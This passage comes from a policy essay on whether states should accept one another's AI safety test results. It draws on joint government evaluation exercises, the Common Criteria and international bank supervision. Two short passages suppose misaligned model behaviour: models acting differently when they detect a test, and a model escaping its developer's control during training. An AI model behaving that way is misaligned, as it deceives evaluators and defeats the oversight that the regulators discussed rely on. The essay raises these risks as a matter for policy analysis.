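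|---|---|
| A test of the danger that worries State B | State A tested attacks on office networks, and State B worries about power stations |
| A method that gives the same answer in other hands | The score depended on settings that the report does not list |
| Results for the version on sale | The developer gave the model more training after the tests |
| Testers independent of the developer | The developer paid the testers and could stop them from publishing |
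| Permission to see the evidence | State A sends a two-page summary and keeps the records secret |

### When governments ran the same tests

Most of the evidence comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025 to match a narrower focus on measurement, according to the UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

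Members have published three joint exercises, and two of them later published a test of their own.

| Test | Models and tasks | Who ran the models | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | The US, British and Singaporean institutes | Scores differed by up to 6.5 points on mathematics and 9.4 on reading |
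| February 2025 | Safety tests in ten languages, and hacking tasks | Singapore for the languages | The exercise compared languages rather than institutes |
| July 2025 | Two AI agents on fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and two open models on hacking | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; the UK, the EU and Australia for hacking | AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and language |
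| Published June 2026 | Three AI agents on 12 routine office, customer service and personal tasks | Singapore and South Korea, separately | On half the tasks, the best agent's success rate was 58% in one country and 35% in the other |

In the first exercise, Singapore initially scored 89.9% on the mathematics problems, against 96.4% for the US institute, even though anyone could download the model, the questions were public, and experts from the three institutes met every week. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the teams exchanged their code and the model's full answers to find out why. The gap came from how each institute's software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much text the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

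The reading comprehension scores differed because the two teams prompted the model differently. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and it scored 82.7. The British team gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, and the British score to what an ordinary user would get. A regulator worried about determined criminals needs a figure like the American one, so State B should find out how hard State A's specialists tried to get the best score from the model.

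Results vary in more ways when the model is an agent, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. In the hacking part of the July 2025 exercise, three institutes ran the same two models on two public collections of practice challenges. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the choice of collection affected success more than any setting the teams varied. With similarly small text limits, one model solved over half the challenges in one collection and barely 5% of those in the other. Scores for "hacking ability" from two authorities could therefore mean very different things if the authorities used different collections.

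The number of attempts matters too. In the easier collection of 79 challenges, one model solved 45 on some of its ten attempts but failed them on others, and the other model did the same on 39. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a network each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting in at least once in ten tries is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

State A could report a 20% success rate and State B 89% for the same model and network if they allowed different numbers of tries. State B can learn little from State A's finding that Model M broke into four of 20 networks until it knows how many tries the model had.

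Singapore and South Korea tested whether running the same tests on separately built software would change the findings. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two countries' institutes agreed on the agents, tasks, scoring criteria and AI grader. The tasks were routine work, such as onboarding new staff, and the files contained private data that the agent should not pass on. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best agent did everything correctly and safely in 58% of its runs on Singapore's software and 35% on South Korea's. It protected the private data almost perfectly on both, so the gap came mainly from how often it finished the job correctly.

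The two institutes ranked the three agents in the same order on each set of six tasks, which would help a buyer choosing between models. A licensing authority, however, usually has to decide whether one model is above or below a limit. If the limit had been a 50% success rate on Singapore's tasks, the best agent would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea.

Grading is another source of error. Testers increasingly use one AI model to grade another's work because people cannot read every transcript. Seah and colleagues found that the AI graders in their study were usually more lenient than people and disagreed with them most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If many of State B's residents speak one of these languages, State B should have people check a sample of State A's grades.

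### Versions, testers and secrets

A model's name is not enough to identify what State A tested. The Network's guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), warns that different companies can run the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money. Testers should therefore record the version, the company running it and every relevant setting. For a closed model such as Model M, State B would have to trust the developer's word on the version unless it required the developer to keep a sealed copy of what State A tested, which officials could later compare with the product on sale.

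*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as people who can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and access to the model. They must also be able to repeat the tests and keep working over time. By this standard, a laboratory's independence is at risk if it depends on free computing credits from an AI company, even if nobody has pressed it to change a result.

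Adan and colleagues also examined what each Network member did in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented run in any of the three. In July 2025 Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them, and the participants scored them with Singapore's methods. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Canada is a high-income country, which suggests that national income is not the whole explanation.

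State B should therefore ask who ran the model rather than count the governments named on the cover. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the February 2025 exercise, names nine participants, but Singapore ran all the language tests. The other participants improved the work by contributing translations and judging the answers, but they did not independently confirm the scores.

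Evidence from tests for dangerous capabilities matters most and is the hardest to share. The American, British and Singaporean teams closed the gap between their mathematics results because they could read one another's code and transcripts. But a transcript from a biological weapons test might contain the instructions that the test was meant to detect. Publishing the questions would also make the test unreliable, since developers could train later models on them, even by accident. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute recommends being as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous material.

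State B would need a confidential route to the rest. State A could let a few of State B's security-cleared specialists read the transcripts on its premises. State B could also send secret questions for State A's staff to run, to check whether State A's test had missed something. Neither arrangement is certain, given the US request to hold models back from British testers. American testing of frontier models is largely classified, and *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, called for the US testing centre to publish some evaluations alongside the classified work.

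### What the Network's guidance settles

The Network published its guidance on 24 July 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance is advisory and does not oblige members to accept each other's results.

Several of its recommendations address problems that arose in the joint exercises. Testers should decide what they want to measure before they start, and should mark every model by the same criteria. They should keep full transcripts, run each question several times, check AI graders against human graders and report the uncertainty in their scores. They should also divide the questions into separate sets. A rule of thumb is to use a handful to explore, 70% to 80% to refine the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Otherwise testers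 may tune the instructions to the same questions they report on, and the score will overstate the model's performance.

The guidance would not remove the gap in reading scores. Testers who follow it may vary the instructions from model to model to find the best each can do, or hold them constant to compare responses to the same prompt. A British and an American team could both follow the guidance, state their different aims and still publish scores nine points apart, though State B would at least know why the scores differed.

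The guidance mostly covers automated tests of capability, which are easy to repeat. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and measures of how a model tends to behave. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so the members have no common view of how many practice networks are too many. State A licensed Model M based mainly on hacking and biological weapons tests, and the guidance does not cover much of that work.

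Other questions remain unsettled among the members. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what testers should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. In the same month NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described the agreement so far as "preliminary consensus" and said its testing centre would continue to advocate for US interests. The United States did not join the July 2025 exercise.

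After the members met in Seoul in July, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) predicted that agreed practice would make evaluations easier to compare and promised more work on agents. The prediction is plausible, but Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, so nobody has yet shown that institutes following the guidance get closer scores.

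Tiedrich (2026) argued in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in use, partly because test conditions differ from real ones. The article appeared on the OECD's AI policy site but is a personal view, not an OECD position. Its steps include balancing standard tests with customised ones, testing throughout a product's life, and fitting tests to the different companies that build and use AI, according to Analysis Group's *Affiliate Lee Tiedrich Charts a Path Toward Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* (2026). Balancing standard and customised tests is the difficult step for recognition, because a standard test is easier for State B to accept, but a test built around State B's hospitals may be more informative.

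Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. This lowers the value of a foreign certificate, but more for some findings than for others. If Model M broke into four networks, it has that ability even if it detected the test. But if it refused every request for help with a weapon, State B knows only how it behaved under State A's conditions. State B would learn little by repeating the test if the repeat looked just as artificial. It would learn more from State A's records of attempts to misuse the model since its release, which the licence already requires the developer to monitor.

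### The Common Criteria

The closest precedent is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A manufacturer writes down what its product protects, from whom and in what setting. A private laboratory tests those claims, and a national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate.

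The standard has seven levels of scrutiny, the Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). ISO, the international standards body, names the lowest two "functionally tested" and "structurally tested". At EAL4 the evaluators also examine some of the product's source code, and EAL7 requires a mathematical proof about the product's design. A higher level means that the product was examined more closely, not that it has more security features.

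Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. A country that wants to issue them must first let experts from other members watch its scheme, which faces further checks later. Countries can also join only to accept certificates, as Cyprus did in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The same option for AI test results would suit the many states that will never have a strong AI testing team.

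The arrangement of May 2000 covered certificates up to EAL4, but the members narrowed it in 2014. Since 8 September that year, it has covered certificates up to EAL2 and those that strictly follow a "collaborative protection profile", according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's certification body. This is a set of requirements and tests for one type of product, which governments, laboratories and manufacturers write together. If a German laboratory examines a firewall to EAL4 without a profile, other members only have to recognise the work up to EAL2. Members still honour the certificates they recognised before the change.

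The main reason for the change was that deep evaluations were hard to compare. At the higher levels, results depend heavily on which weaknesses the evaluators think to look for, so two competent laboratories could follow the standard and examine different things. Manufacturers also choose and pay the laboratory, which gives them a reason to look for a lenient one. A shared profile specifies the tests, so less depends on the laboratory's judgment.

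A product could be certified at a high assurance level without being tested against the threats a buyer faced. In 2002 Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, against a profile that assumed well-managed users and only casual attempts to break in. Microsoft continued to issue patches for serious flaws. A hospital that took the certificate as evidence of protection against professional criminals would have misunderstood it.

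### Why the deepest tests stay in small groups

Governments had other reasons to keep high-level evaluations at home. To judge whether a smart card can resist an expert attacker, evaluators need its design secrets and the best attack methods known. A government that shares those methods tells its partners how to break cards its own citizens carry. Some certifiers are also close to intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency runs the American scheme, and a foreign government might doubt that an agency that exploits flaws would disclose every one it found.

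A smaller European group, SOG-IS, went further than the worldwide arrangement. The SOG-IS (2010) agreement has an annex on "technical domains", such as smart cards, under which members accept each other's certificates above EAL4 if they come from bodies that have qualified for that domain. Under the earlier SOG-IS (1999) agreement, a member had "no obligation" to recognise a certificate if it was considering the product for protecting classified information.

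Tests of dangerous AI capabilities resemble the evaluations that governments withheld. They depend on skilled people trying many ways to get a model to help, and both the methods and the results are sensitive. Many countries will probably accept one another's automated tests, while two or three allies with similar secrecy rules share results from hacking and biology tests.

State B is in a weaker position than a government that rejects a foreign smart card certificate for its own secret work, because that government can buy from someone else or test the card itself. Model M would be on sale to everyone in State B, which may have no specialists who can test a model for biological weapons risks. State B would therefore most need foreign results on the subject that State A is least willing to discuss. State A could still share a signed finding, the number of attempts, the time its experts spent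 and their reasons for confidence, while withholding the questions and transcripts. State B could then reject a weak review, but it could not confirm a strong one.

### Whether to start now

The case for delaying recognition rests on the joint exercises. If governments' results can differ by several points on school mathematics, a regulator should hesitate to accept a foreign judgment about weapons. Recognition could also entrench poor methods, because a state that has promised to accept a test has less reason to look for its faults, and developers would learn to pass it.

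The same exercises also support starting mutual recognition. Singapore found the fault in its mathematics score because two other institutes had tested the same model. Working alone, it could have published 89.9% without discovering the error. Later exercises also built on earlier ones. In July 2025 the participants used two AI graders instead of one, and kept the graders' verdicts separate from the sheets on which people recorded their own. The Common Criteria members began with broad recognition and narrowed it after 14 years of experience, which they could not have gained without recognising some results first.

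State B can use State A's figures now without promising to accept its verdicts. To measure how much their results differ, the two authorities could both test the same open models every few months, on the same 20 practice networks and with the same number of attempts. If their counts usually differed by no more than one network, State B, whose limit is two, could treat a report of none or one as within the limit and a report of four or more as over it. It would repeat the test only when State A reported two or three. Model M, with four, would be over the limit by either authority's count. But if the counts often differed by three, every report from none to five would be in doubt, and State B would have to run most of the tests itself.

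## How recognition changes the standards themselves: lessons from bank supervision

State B could use comparisons of test results to judge when to trust a report from State A. This would not prevent licence shopping, because a developer could still take its model to the most lenient authority whose licence State B accepts.

### Licence shopping in numbers

Suppose State B accepts licences from three states, each of which reviews its own developers' models. As before, State A misses 20% of the dangerous models it reviews. State C is stricter than State A, and State D is more lenient.

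| State | Dangerous models its authority misses | Share of all applications it reviews | Missed models, per 100 dangerous models in all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| A | 20% | 30% | 6 |
| D | 40% | 10% | 4 |

If dangerous models are equally common in each state, the share that slips through is the average of the three miss rates, weighted by applications:

0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 16%

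If developers may choose their authority and all of them choose State D, 40% slip through, even though no authority has become more lenient and no parliament has changed a law.

Probably only some developers would move, but even a small shift can do a lot of damage if those who move have dangerous models. Suppose the three states receive 1,000 applications, of which 20 are for dangerous models. Under the original arrangement, State C reviews 12 of the 20, State A six and State D two, and on average 3.2 are approved. Now suppose half the developers of dangerous models in States C and A apply to State D instead, perhaps because they know their safeguards are weak. State D's applications rise only from 100 to 109, which few officials would notice, but the average number of dangerous models approved rises to 5.6, or 28% of the 20.

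Shopping for a licence does not have to lower standards. If hospitals and banks trusted State C's licence more than the others, developers might all apply there, and the figure would fall to 10%. A developer might also prefer an authority because its staff are quick and competent. Standards are most at risk when buyers cannot tell one licence from another, because developers then have no commercial reason to choose the stricter review. State C might also relax its own rules to win developers back.

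Recognition can also raise standards, because a lenient state's developers can lose access to other markets. Suppose State B accepts licences only from authorities that miss at most 20% of dangerous models. State D's developers would lose that market unless their authority improved. If it improved to 20%, and every developer applied at home, the overall share of dangerous models missed would fall from 16% to 14%. But if developers could still choose where to apply, and all chose one of the two states at 20%, the overall share would be 20%. State B would then be worse off than when each state reviewed its own developers, even though State D's authority had halved its miss rate.

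State B would also struggle to apply such a minimum, since it can only estimate how many dangerous models an authority misses.

### What happened when states had to accept foreign companies

Economists cannot yet measure licence shopping among AI developers, but they can study a close parallel in company law. Between 1999 and 2003 the EU's Court of Justice decided three cases, Centros, Überseering and Inspire Art, that let a company register in one member state and do all its business in another. Inspire Art had registered in England and operated entirely in the Netherlands. The Court allowed this even if the company had registered abroad only to avoid the Dutch minimum capital rule, which set the sum that founders had to put into a new company. Many countries had such rules to protect creditors. The United Kingdom had the simplest and cheapest registration in the EU.

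In *Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (2007), Becht, Mayer and Wagner examined more than two million companies that registered in the United Kingdom between 1997 and 2006. From 2003 to 2006, people in other EU states set up over 67,000 private companies there that had no UK operations, more than 41,000 of them from Germany. The annual average per EU state rose from 146 before the rulings to 671 afterwards. Registrations from countries outside the EU, which the rulings did not cover, did not rise similarly, so the change in the law was very probably the cause.

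Founders left mainly to save money. Departures were highest from countries with high minimum capital and set-up costs, while the length and complexity of the home procedure made no difference. Foreign law and language did not deter founders much, partly because specialist agents handled the paperwork. Similar agents would probably appear for AI licences, since a consultancy could learn how one lenient authority works and sell that knowledge to many developers.

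Governments then changed their own rules. By 2007, France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands had all cut or abolished their minimum capital requirements or were doing so, and the Dutch and German consultation papers gave competition from British company law as a reason. After the French and Spanish reforms, the rapid growth in firms from those countries registering abroad stopped. *Minimum Capital and Cross-Border Firm Formation in Europe*, which covers 31 countries from 1995 to 2020, reports that many of them made similar reductions.

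Whether this was a loss depends on what the rule had achieved. When Norway cut its minimum from $17,000 to $5,000, the number of new companies roughly doubled, and *Financial Constraints and Selection into Entrepreneurship* (Bacher, Fagereng and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that the extra founders were less able. Minimum capital requirements may therefore have kept out many people while doing little to protect creditors. But founders were avoiding the rule's cost, so they would have had the same reason to avoid a rule that worked well. Similarly, an AI developer that can choose its licensing authority will avoid an expensive test for biological weapons just as it would avoid a pointless form.

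The comparison has limits. The companies that moved were small, typically with two directors, and Becht and colleagues found no effect on public limited companies. A leading AI developer has a reputation to protect and may be less willing to move. On the other hand, EU law bars member states from charging the kind of tax that Delaware collects from companies registered there, so the United Kingdom had little to gain from foreign founders. A state that licensed Model M could hope for jobs, investment and data centres, and would have a stronger motive to compete.

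As a simple defence, Irish law required anyone who registered a private company in Ireland to declare that it would do some real business there and have at least one resident director. State B could likewise accept a licence only from the state where the developer does most of its research. This would stop a developer from sending only its paperwork to State D, but not from moving its researchers there.

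### Banks and lenient supervisors

Banks can move loans and investments as well as their registered address, and they too favour lighter rules. Houston, Lin and Ma's *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012) covers the loans and investments that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. These holdings grew by an average of 2.9% a year. Other things being equal, they grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most. Growth was also about 1.25 percentage points lower where the bank supervisor was independent of the government.

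Lax bank rules attracted much less money to countries with weak courts and poor protection for lenders. Differences between regimes mattered most when the receiving country was rich and had strong property rights. A frontier AI developer likewise needs reliable electricity, chips, skilled staff and dependable courts, so State B should worry less about a remote country with no AI law than about a prosperous, well-run one with a lenient licensing authority.

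Other evidence is more reassuring. Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, reported research with Andrew Karolyi on 916 foreign takeovers of banks between 1995 and 2012. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter supervision than the countries where they bought banks, which suggests they wanted to escape restrictions, but they did not particularly seek out the worst-regulated countries. The acquired bank's share price also rose more when the buyer came from a stricter regime, possibly because the buyer brought its home country's supervision with it. However, share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and investors do not bear all the losses when a bank fails.

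Common rules would not remove the incentive to shop for a lenient regulator, because officials can apply the same rules differently. American law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule that the banks do not choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* used this rotation to compare them, and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who reversed some of those downgrades. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The Basel grades cover only the text of the rules, so they would not have shown this difference, and a body that certified whole AI regimes could easily overlook such differences too.

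There are arguments about AI but no data. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 article, warned that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to places with fewer restrictions. It proposed that countries recognise one another's core safety standards, and that developers keep auditable records of how they train, test and monitor their models. These records would help State B detect a weak review, provided someone other than the developer checked them.

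### Home and host supervisors

Bank supervisors faced these problems decades ago. A bank's home supervisor is the authority in the country where the bank has its head office, and a host supervisor is the authority in any other country where it operates. State A would be Model M's home state and State B a host. In 1975 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, the main industrial countries, agreed non-binding principles for dividing the work, which became known as the Concordat after a revision in 1983. They recommended that the home supervisor oversee the whole group and the host oversee what the bank did locally.

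The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed what could go wrong. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran it largely from London. Luxembourg's officials were nominally responsible for a group that did nearly all its business elsewhere. Until 1987 different accountants audited the two main banks, so no auditor saw all the accounts, and managers hid large losses by moving money between parts of the group. On 5 July 1991 regulators in several countries shut it down together, and depositors and other creditors faced losses of billions of dollars.

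An AI developer could split itself up in a similar way, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone. It might hold its licence in State D, train its models in State A and sell them through a company in State C. Each authority could supervise its own part competently while nobody checked whether the model on sale was the one State D had licensed.

### The minimum standards of 1992

The Basel Committee responded to BCCI's collapse a year later by turning parts of the Concordat into standards that its members expected one another to meet. *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) contains four such standards, and each has a plausible AI counterpart.

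| Standard for banks | Counterpart for Model M |
|---|---|
| A capable home authority supervises the whole group on consolidated information, meaning figures that combine all its offices and subsidiaries | State A supervises everything the developer does, including its unreleased models and its data centres abroad |
| The home and host authorities both consent before a bank opens abroad | State A approves the export, and State B then decides whether to admit the model |
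| The home authority can gather information from the bank's foreign offices | State A can inspect the developer's operations in State B |
| A host that finds any standard unmet can restrict or bar the bank | State B can limit Model M to certain users or refuse it |

The home authority must check, through inspections or other means, that the consolidated figures it receives are reliable. It must also be able to stop a bank from adopting a structure that hinders supervision or from opening in particular countries. These powers would have mattered with BCCI, whose structure hindered oversight.

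The host has to judge the home authority for itself, by looking at its legal powers, its administrative practice and how it has behaved in past dealings. If the home authority falls short, the host may give it credit to the extent that it is "actively working" to improve. Otherwise the host should keep the bank out unless it is prepared to supervise the local operation on a stand-alone basis. If State A's regime were weak, State B would likewise have to exclude Model M or do the review that recognition was meant to avoid.

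Under the standards, an authority that believes the usual division of work does not suit a particular bank must also say so and negotiate another. If it does nothing, it is treated as having accepted the usual division. A similar rule for AI would prevent States A and C from each assuming that the other was supervising a developer with offices in both.

The standards depended on host countries being willing to refuse banks, and opinions differed on how much they would achieve. A law journal article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), concluded that they did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use to avoid it. Zagaris (1992), in *Basle Committee on Banking Supervision Issues New Standards for International Bank Operations*, expected the real pressure to fall on small jurisdictions that did not meet them. Practical difficulties followed, and the Basel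 Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) gave 29 recommendations for overcoming them, produced by a joint working group with supervisors from offshore centres.

### How the United States judged Chinese supervision

The United States wrote such a refusal into law. BCCI had secretly controlled a bank in Washington, and in December 1991 Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Before a foreign bank could open or buy a bank in the United States, the Federal Reserve had to consider whether authorities in its home country subjected it to "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis". For two decades no Chinese bank passed this test to buy an American bank. Mondaq's *Fed Gives Green Light for Controlling Investments in US Banks* explains that Chinese banks did open branches, under a lower standard that required only that China be actively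 working towards consolidated supervision.

On 9 May 2012, the Federal Reserve's *Order Approving Acquisition of Shares of a Bank* (2012) let the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) buy up to 80% of the American arm of the Bank of East Asia. ICBC had assets of about $2.5 trillion, while the bank it was buying had $780 million and 13 branches. The purchase would barely affect ICBC's size, but the law still required the Federal Reserve to examine how China supervised the whole of ICBC.

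The Federal Reserve used something much like an outcome test. It held that a country could achieve consolidated supervision in different ways, and took the Basel Committee's core principles as its benchmark. It looked at the powers and practice of the China Banking Regulatory Commission, which China had set up in 2003. Chinese law did not set how often officials had to inspect a bank, but the Federal Reserve accepted that in practice they inspected the largest ones frequently. It also considered the monthly to annual reports that banks had to file, the outside audits, the limits on lending to a single borrower, and the regulator's power to fine banks, suspend their business and replace their managers.

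It did not depend on Chinese accounts alone. The International Monetary Fund had recently rated China's overall compliance with the core principles satisfactory, while listing areas for improvement. American supervisors had attended a 2009 meeting of ICBC's supervisors from several countries and had their own records of ICBC's business in the United States. The Chinese regulator had signed a statement of cooperation on sharing information, and ICBC promised to provide whatever American officials needed, where the law allowed.

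The reasoning was weakest on ownership. The Chinese government owned about 70.7% of ICBC, so one part of the state was supervising a company that another part owned. Two state investment companies also needed approval as ICBC's owners. The Federal Reserve accepted that China's cabinet, the State Council, oversaw them adequately, even though the State Council appointed their board members. State B would face a harder version of this problem if State A's government had a stake in Model M's developer.

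The finding covered only ICBC, and the law required the Federal Reserve to reassess whenever ICBC or another Chinese bank applied. The Federal Reserve made separate findings at the same time for two other Chinese banks seeking to open branches. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve "CCS" Determinations Open Door to Chinese Acquisitions of U.S. Banks* (2012), a law firm's note, predicted that the decisions would make further purchases possible. The Associated Press (2012) reported that the approvals came a week after high-level talks between the two governments.

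Chinese supervision improved while Chinese banks were waiting for access, which fits the argument that the prospect of access raises standards. It doesn't prove the argument, because China also had domestic reasons to want safer banks. The intermediate step seems useful for AI. State B could admit Model M to a limited group of users while State A was still building its authority, and grant full recognition only once State A could supervise the entire developer.

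### When the home state enforces the host's rule

Consolidated supervision makes the home state responsible for supervising the whole bank, but under its own rules. One part of the Basel standards, the countercyclical capital buffer, instead makes the home supervisor apply rates set by foreign authorities. The buffer is extra capital that banks must build up when lending in a country is growing dangerously fast. Each country's authority sets the rate for loans made there, normally between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.

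A host cannot easily impose the rate on every lender. As the ECB (2019) explains, when a foreign bank lends directly across the border or through a branch, the loans fall under its home supervisor. If only domestic banks had to hold more capital, foreign banks could lend more in their place, and the host's rule would mainly move the risk to banks the host did not control. The home supervisor therefore has to apply the host's rate to those loans, an arrangement called jurisdictional reciprocity.

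The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* sets out the calculation. A bank's rate is the average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by the capital it must hold against private-sector loans in each country. If 60% of that capital relates to loans in a country with a 2% rate and 40% to loans in a country with a 1% rate, the bank's rate is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 1% = 1.6%

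The rate then applies to all of a bank's risk-weighted assets, so a bank with €100 billion of them must hold an extra €1.6 billion. A bank that falls short can keep lending but faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

The home supervisor must apply at least the host country's rate, but it does not have to go above 2.5%. If the first country raised its rate to 4%, the bank's home supervisor would have to count it only as 2.5%, which would give an average of 1.9% instead of 2.8%. Increases normally take effect after up to 12 months' notice, while cuts apply immediately. The Bank for International Settlements publishes the current rates. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) stresses that countries do not transfer any power to each other, because the home authority still sets and enforces the requirement on its own banks.

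A developer that sells Model M over the internet is much like a bank that lends across a border. It may have no office, staff or money in State B. State B could fine the developer but might never collect, or it could block the service for everyone, including customers who had done nothing wrong. State A's authority has better tools, because it can inspect the developer and withdraw its licence.

Suppose State B wants the developer to stop Model M from producing mass political messages written as if by invented voters, and to retest the model's safeguards in State B's languages after major updates. Under a reciprocity agreement, State A would add both conditions to Model M's licence for users in State B, so breaking either one would breach State A's licence. This reverses American substituted compliance, in which the host country can punish a breach of the home country's rule.

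The details of the buffer suggest terms for the agreement. State A could apply stricter conditions than State B's but not weaker ones. The two states would agree in advance which kinds of condition State A had to enforce, since State A might refuse to help State B censor criticism of its government. State B would publish its conditions and give notice before tightening them, though 12 months' notice would be too long for AI. Banks must also assign a loan to the country where its ultimate guarantor resides, even if the immediate borrower is elsewhere. Similarly, State B's conditions should apply if a company in State C used Model M to serve patients in State B.

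This averaging would not work for AI safeguards. A bank can meet an averaged requirement of 1.6% because capital is a quantity, but a developer cannot apply 60% of a safeguard. Conditions on the service can differ by country, but security for the model weights has to cover every copy, so the strictest participating state would set the security rule for all the others.

State A also has less reason to cooperate than a bank supervisor does. Most members of the Basel Committee are both home and host, so a supervisor that applies a foreign rate to its own banks can expect the same in return. If State B has no developers, it cannot reciprocate by adding State A's conditions to its own licences. State A's officials would be spending time and annoying a major company to protect foreigners. State B could pay for the extra inspections or offer something else State A values, such as testers who speak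 State B's languages.

### What refusal can and cannot stop

Recognition decisions give State B control over what happens on its own territory, but that control addresses only some of the dangers from Model M and its developer.

| Danger | What State B gains by refusing recognition |
|---|---|
| Harm to customers who buy Model M in State B | Prevents most of it, though some people will evade the block |
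| Companies in State B host the model on local computers | Can prohibit this and inspect the data centres |
| A criminal in State A uses Model M to attack a hospital in State B | Almost nothing |
| An accident while the developer is training a model, or using one internally, in State A | Nothing |
| Thieves steal the weights from State A | Nothing |
| The developer publishes the weights | Can bar local companies from using them, but cannot stop private copying |

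The dangers in the lower half of the table are among the most serious because they do not depend on State B's customers. A model that escaped its developer's control during training, perhaps before the developer had applied for a licence, could still affect State B through the internet. By then, it would be too late for State B to protect itself by keeping the finished product off its market.

Refusal could leave State B more exposed. If criminals elsewhere use Model M to find flaws in software, State B's hospitals might want the same model to find and repair those flaws first. The developer would also have no duty to send incident reports to a country where it did no business, so State B could be the last to hear about a theft that threatened its residents.

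Bank supervision suggests a better use of the recognition decision. When ICBC wanted to buy a bank with 13 branches, the Federal Reserve asked how Chinese officials supervised the entire ICBC group. State B could make recognition of Model M depend on how State A supervises the developer's training, internal use and security, and on whether State A has any say before the developer publishes weights. State B cannot inspect those activities itself, but it can ask State A for evidence that someone inspects them.

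### Bargaining with the few states that host developers

How much State A would concede depends on what the developer stands to lose. Suppose State B supplies 3% of the developer's profit. If State B demanded a safeguard that cost 1% of profit, the developer would probably accept it. If the safeguard cost 5%, the developer would do better to leave State B. But if ten states of the same size made the same demand, 30% of its profit would be at stake, and the safeguard would still cost only 5%, because the developer pays only once to build it into the model. States without developers therefore gain a lot by agreeing on their conditions before any of them negotiates with State A.

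In banking, the countries that pressed for higher standards also controlled the markets that foreign banks most wanted to enter. ICBC, for example, wanted to expand in the United States, and Zagaris predicted that large countries would put pressure on small ones. In frontier AI the pressure would largely run the other way, because most countries would be asking the United States to tighten supervision of companies whose products they need. A group that refused Model M would suffer much of the harm itself, and some members would be tempted to settle early.

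A threat of refusal is therefore a weak tool for State B, particularly if only one or two states could supply a model as good. State B would do better to offer faster approval, since each week it spends repeating the hacking tests delays sales by State A's developer. It could accept those tests without a second review if State A inspected the developer's internal use of its models and warned State B within 24 hours of any theft of weights. State B would give up a check that adds little and gain information about dangers that it cannot keep out.

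## How equivalence decisions become political

When one state offers another faster approval in return for better supervision, they are still bargaining about safety. Governments also use recognition to get things that have little to do with the product, such as a treaty or better treatment for one of their own companies.

Several features make recognition useful as a political tool. The recognising state decides alone, so nobody can stop it from refusing. Its criteria usually leave room for judgment, so officials can find a respectable reason for either answer. A refusal may shut foreign companies out of a large market. The refusing state seldom has to justify itself in detail, because other countries have no right to a favourable decision.

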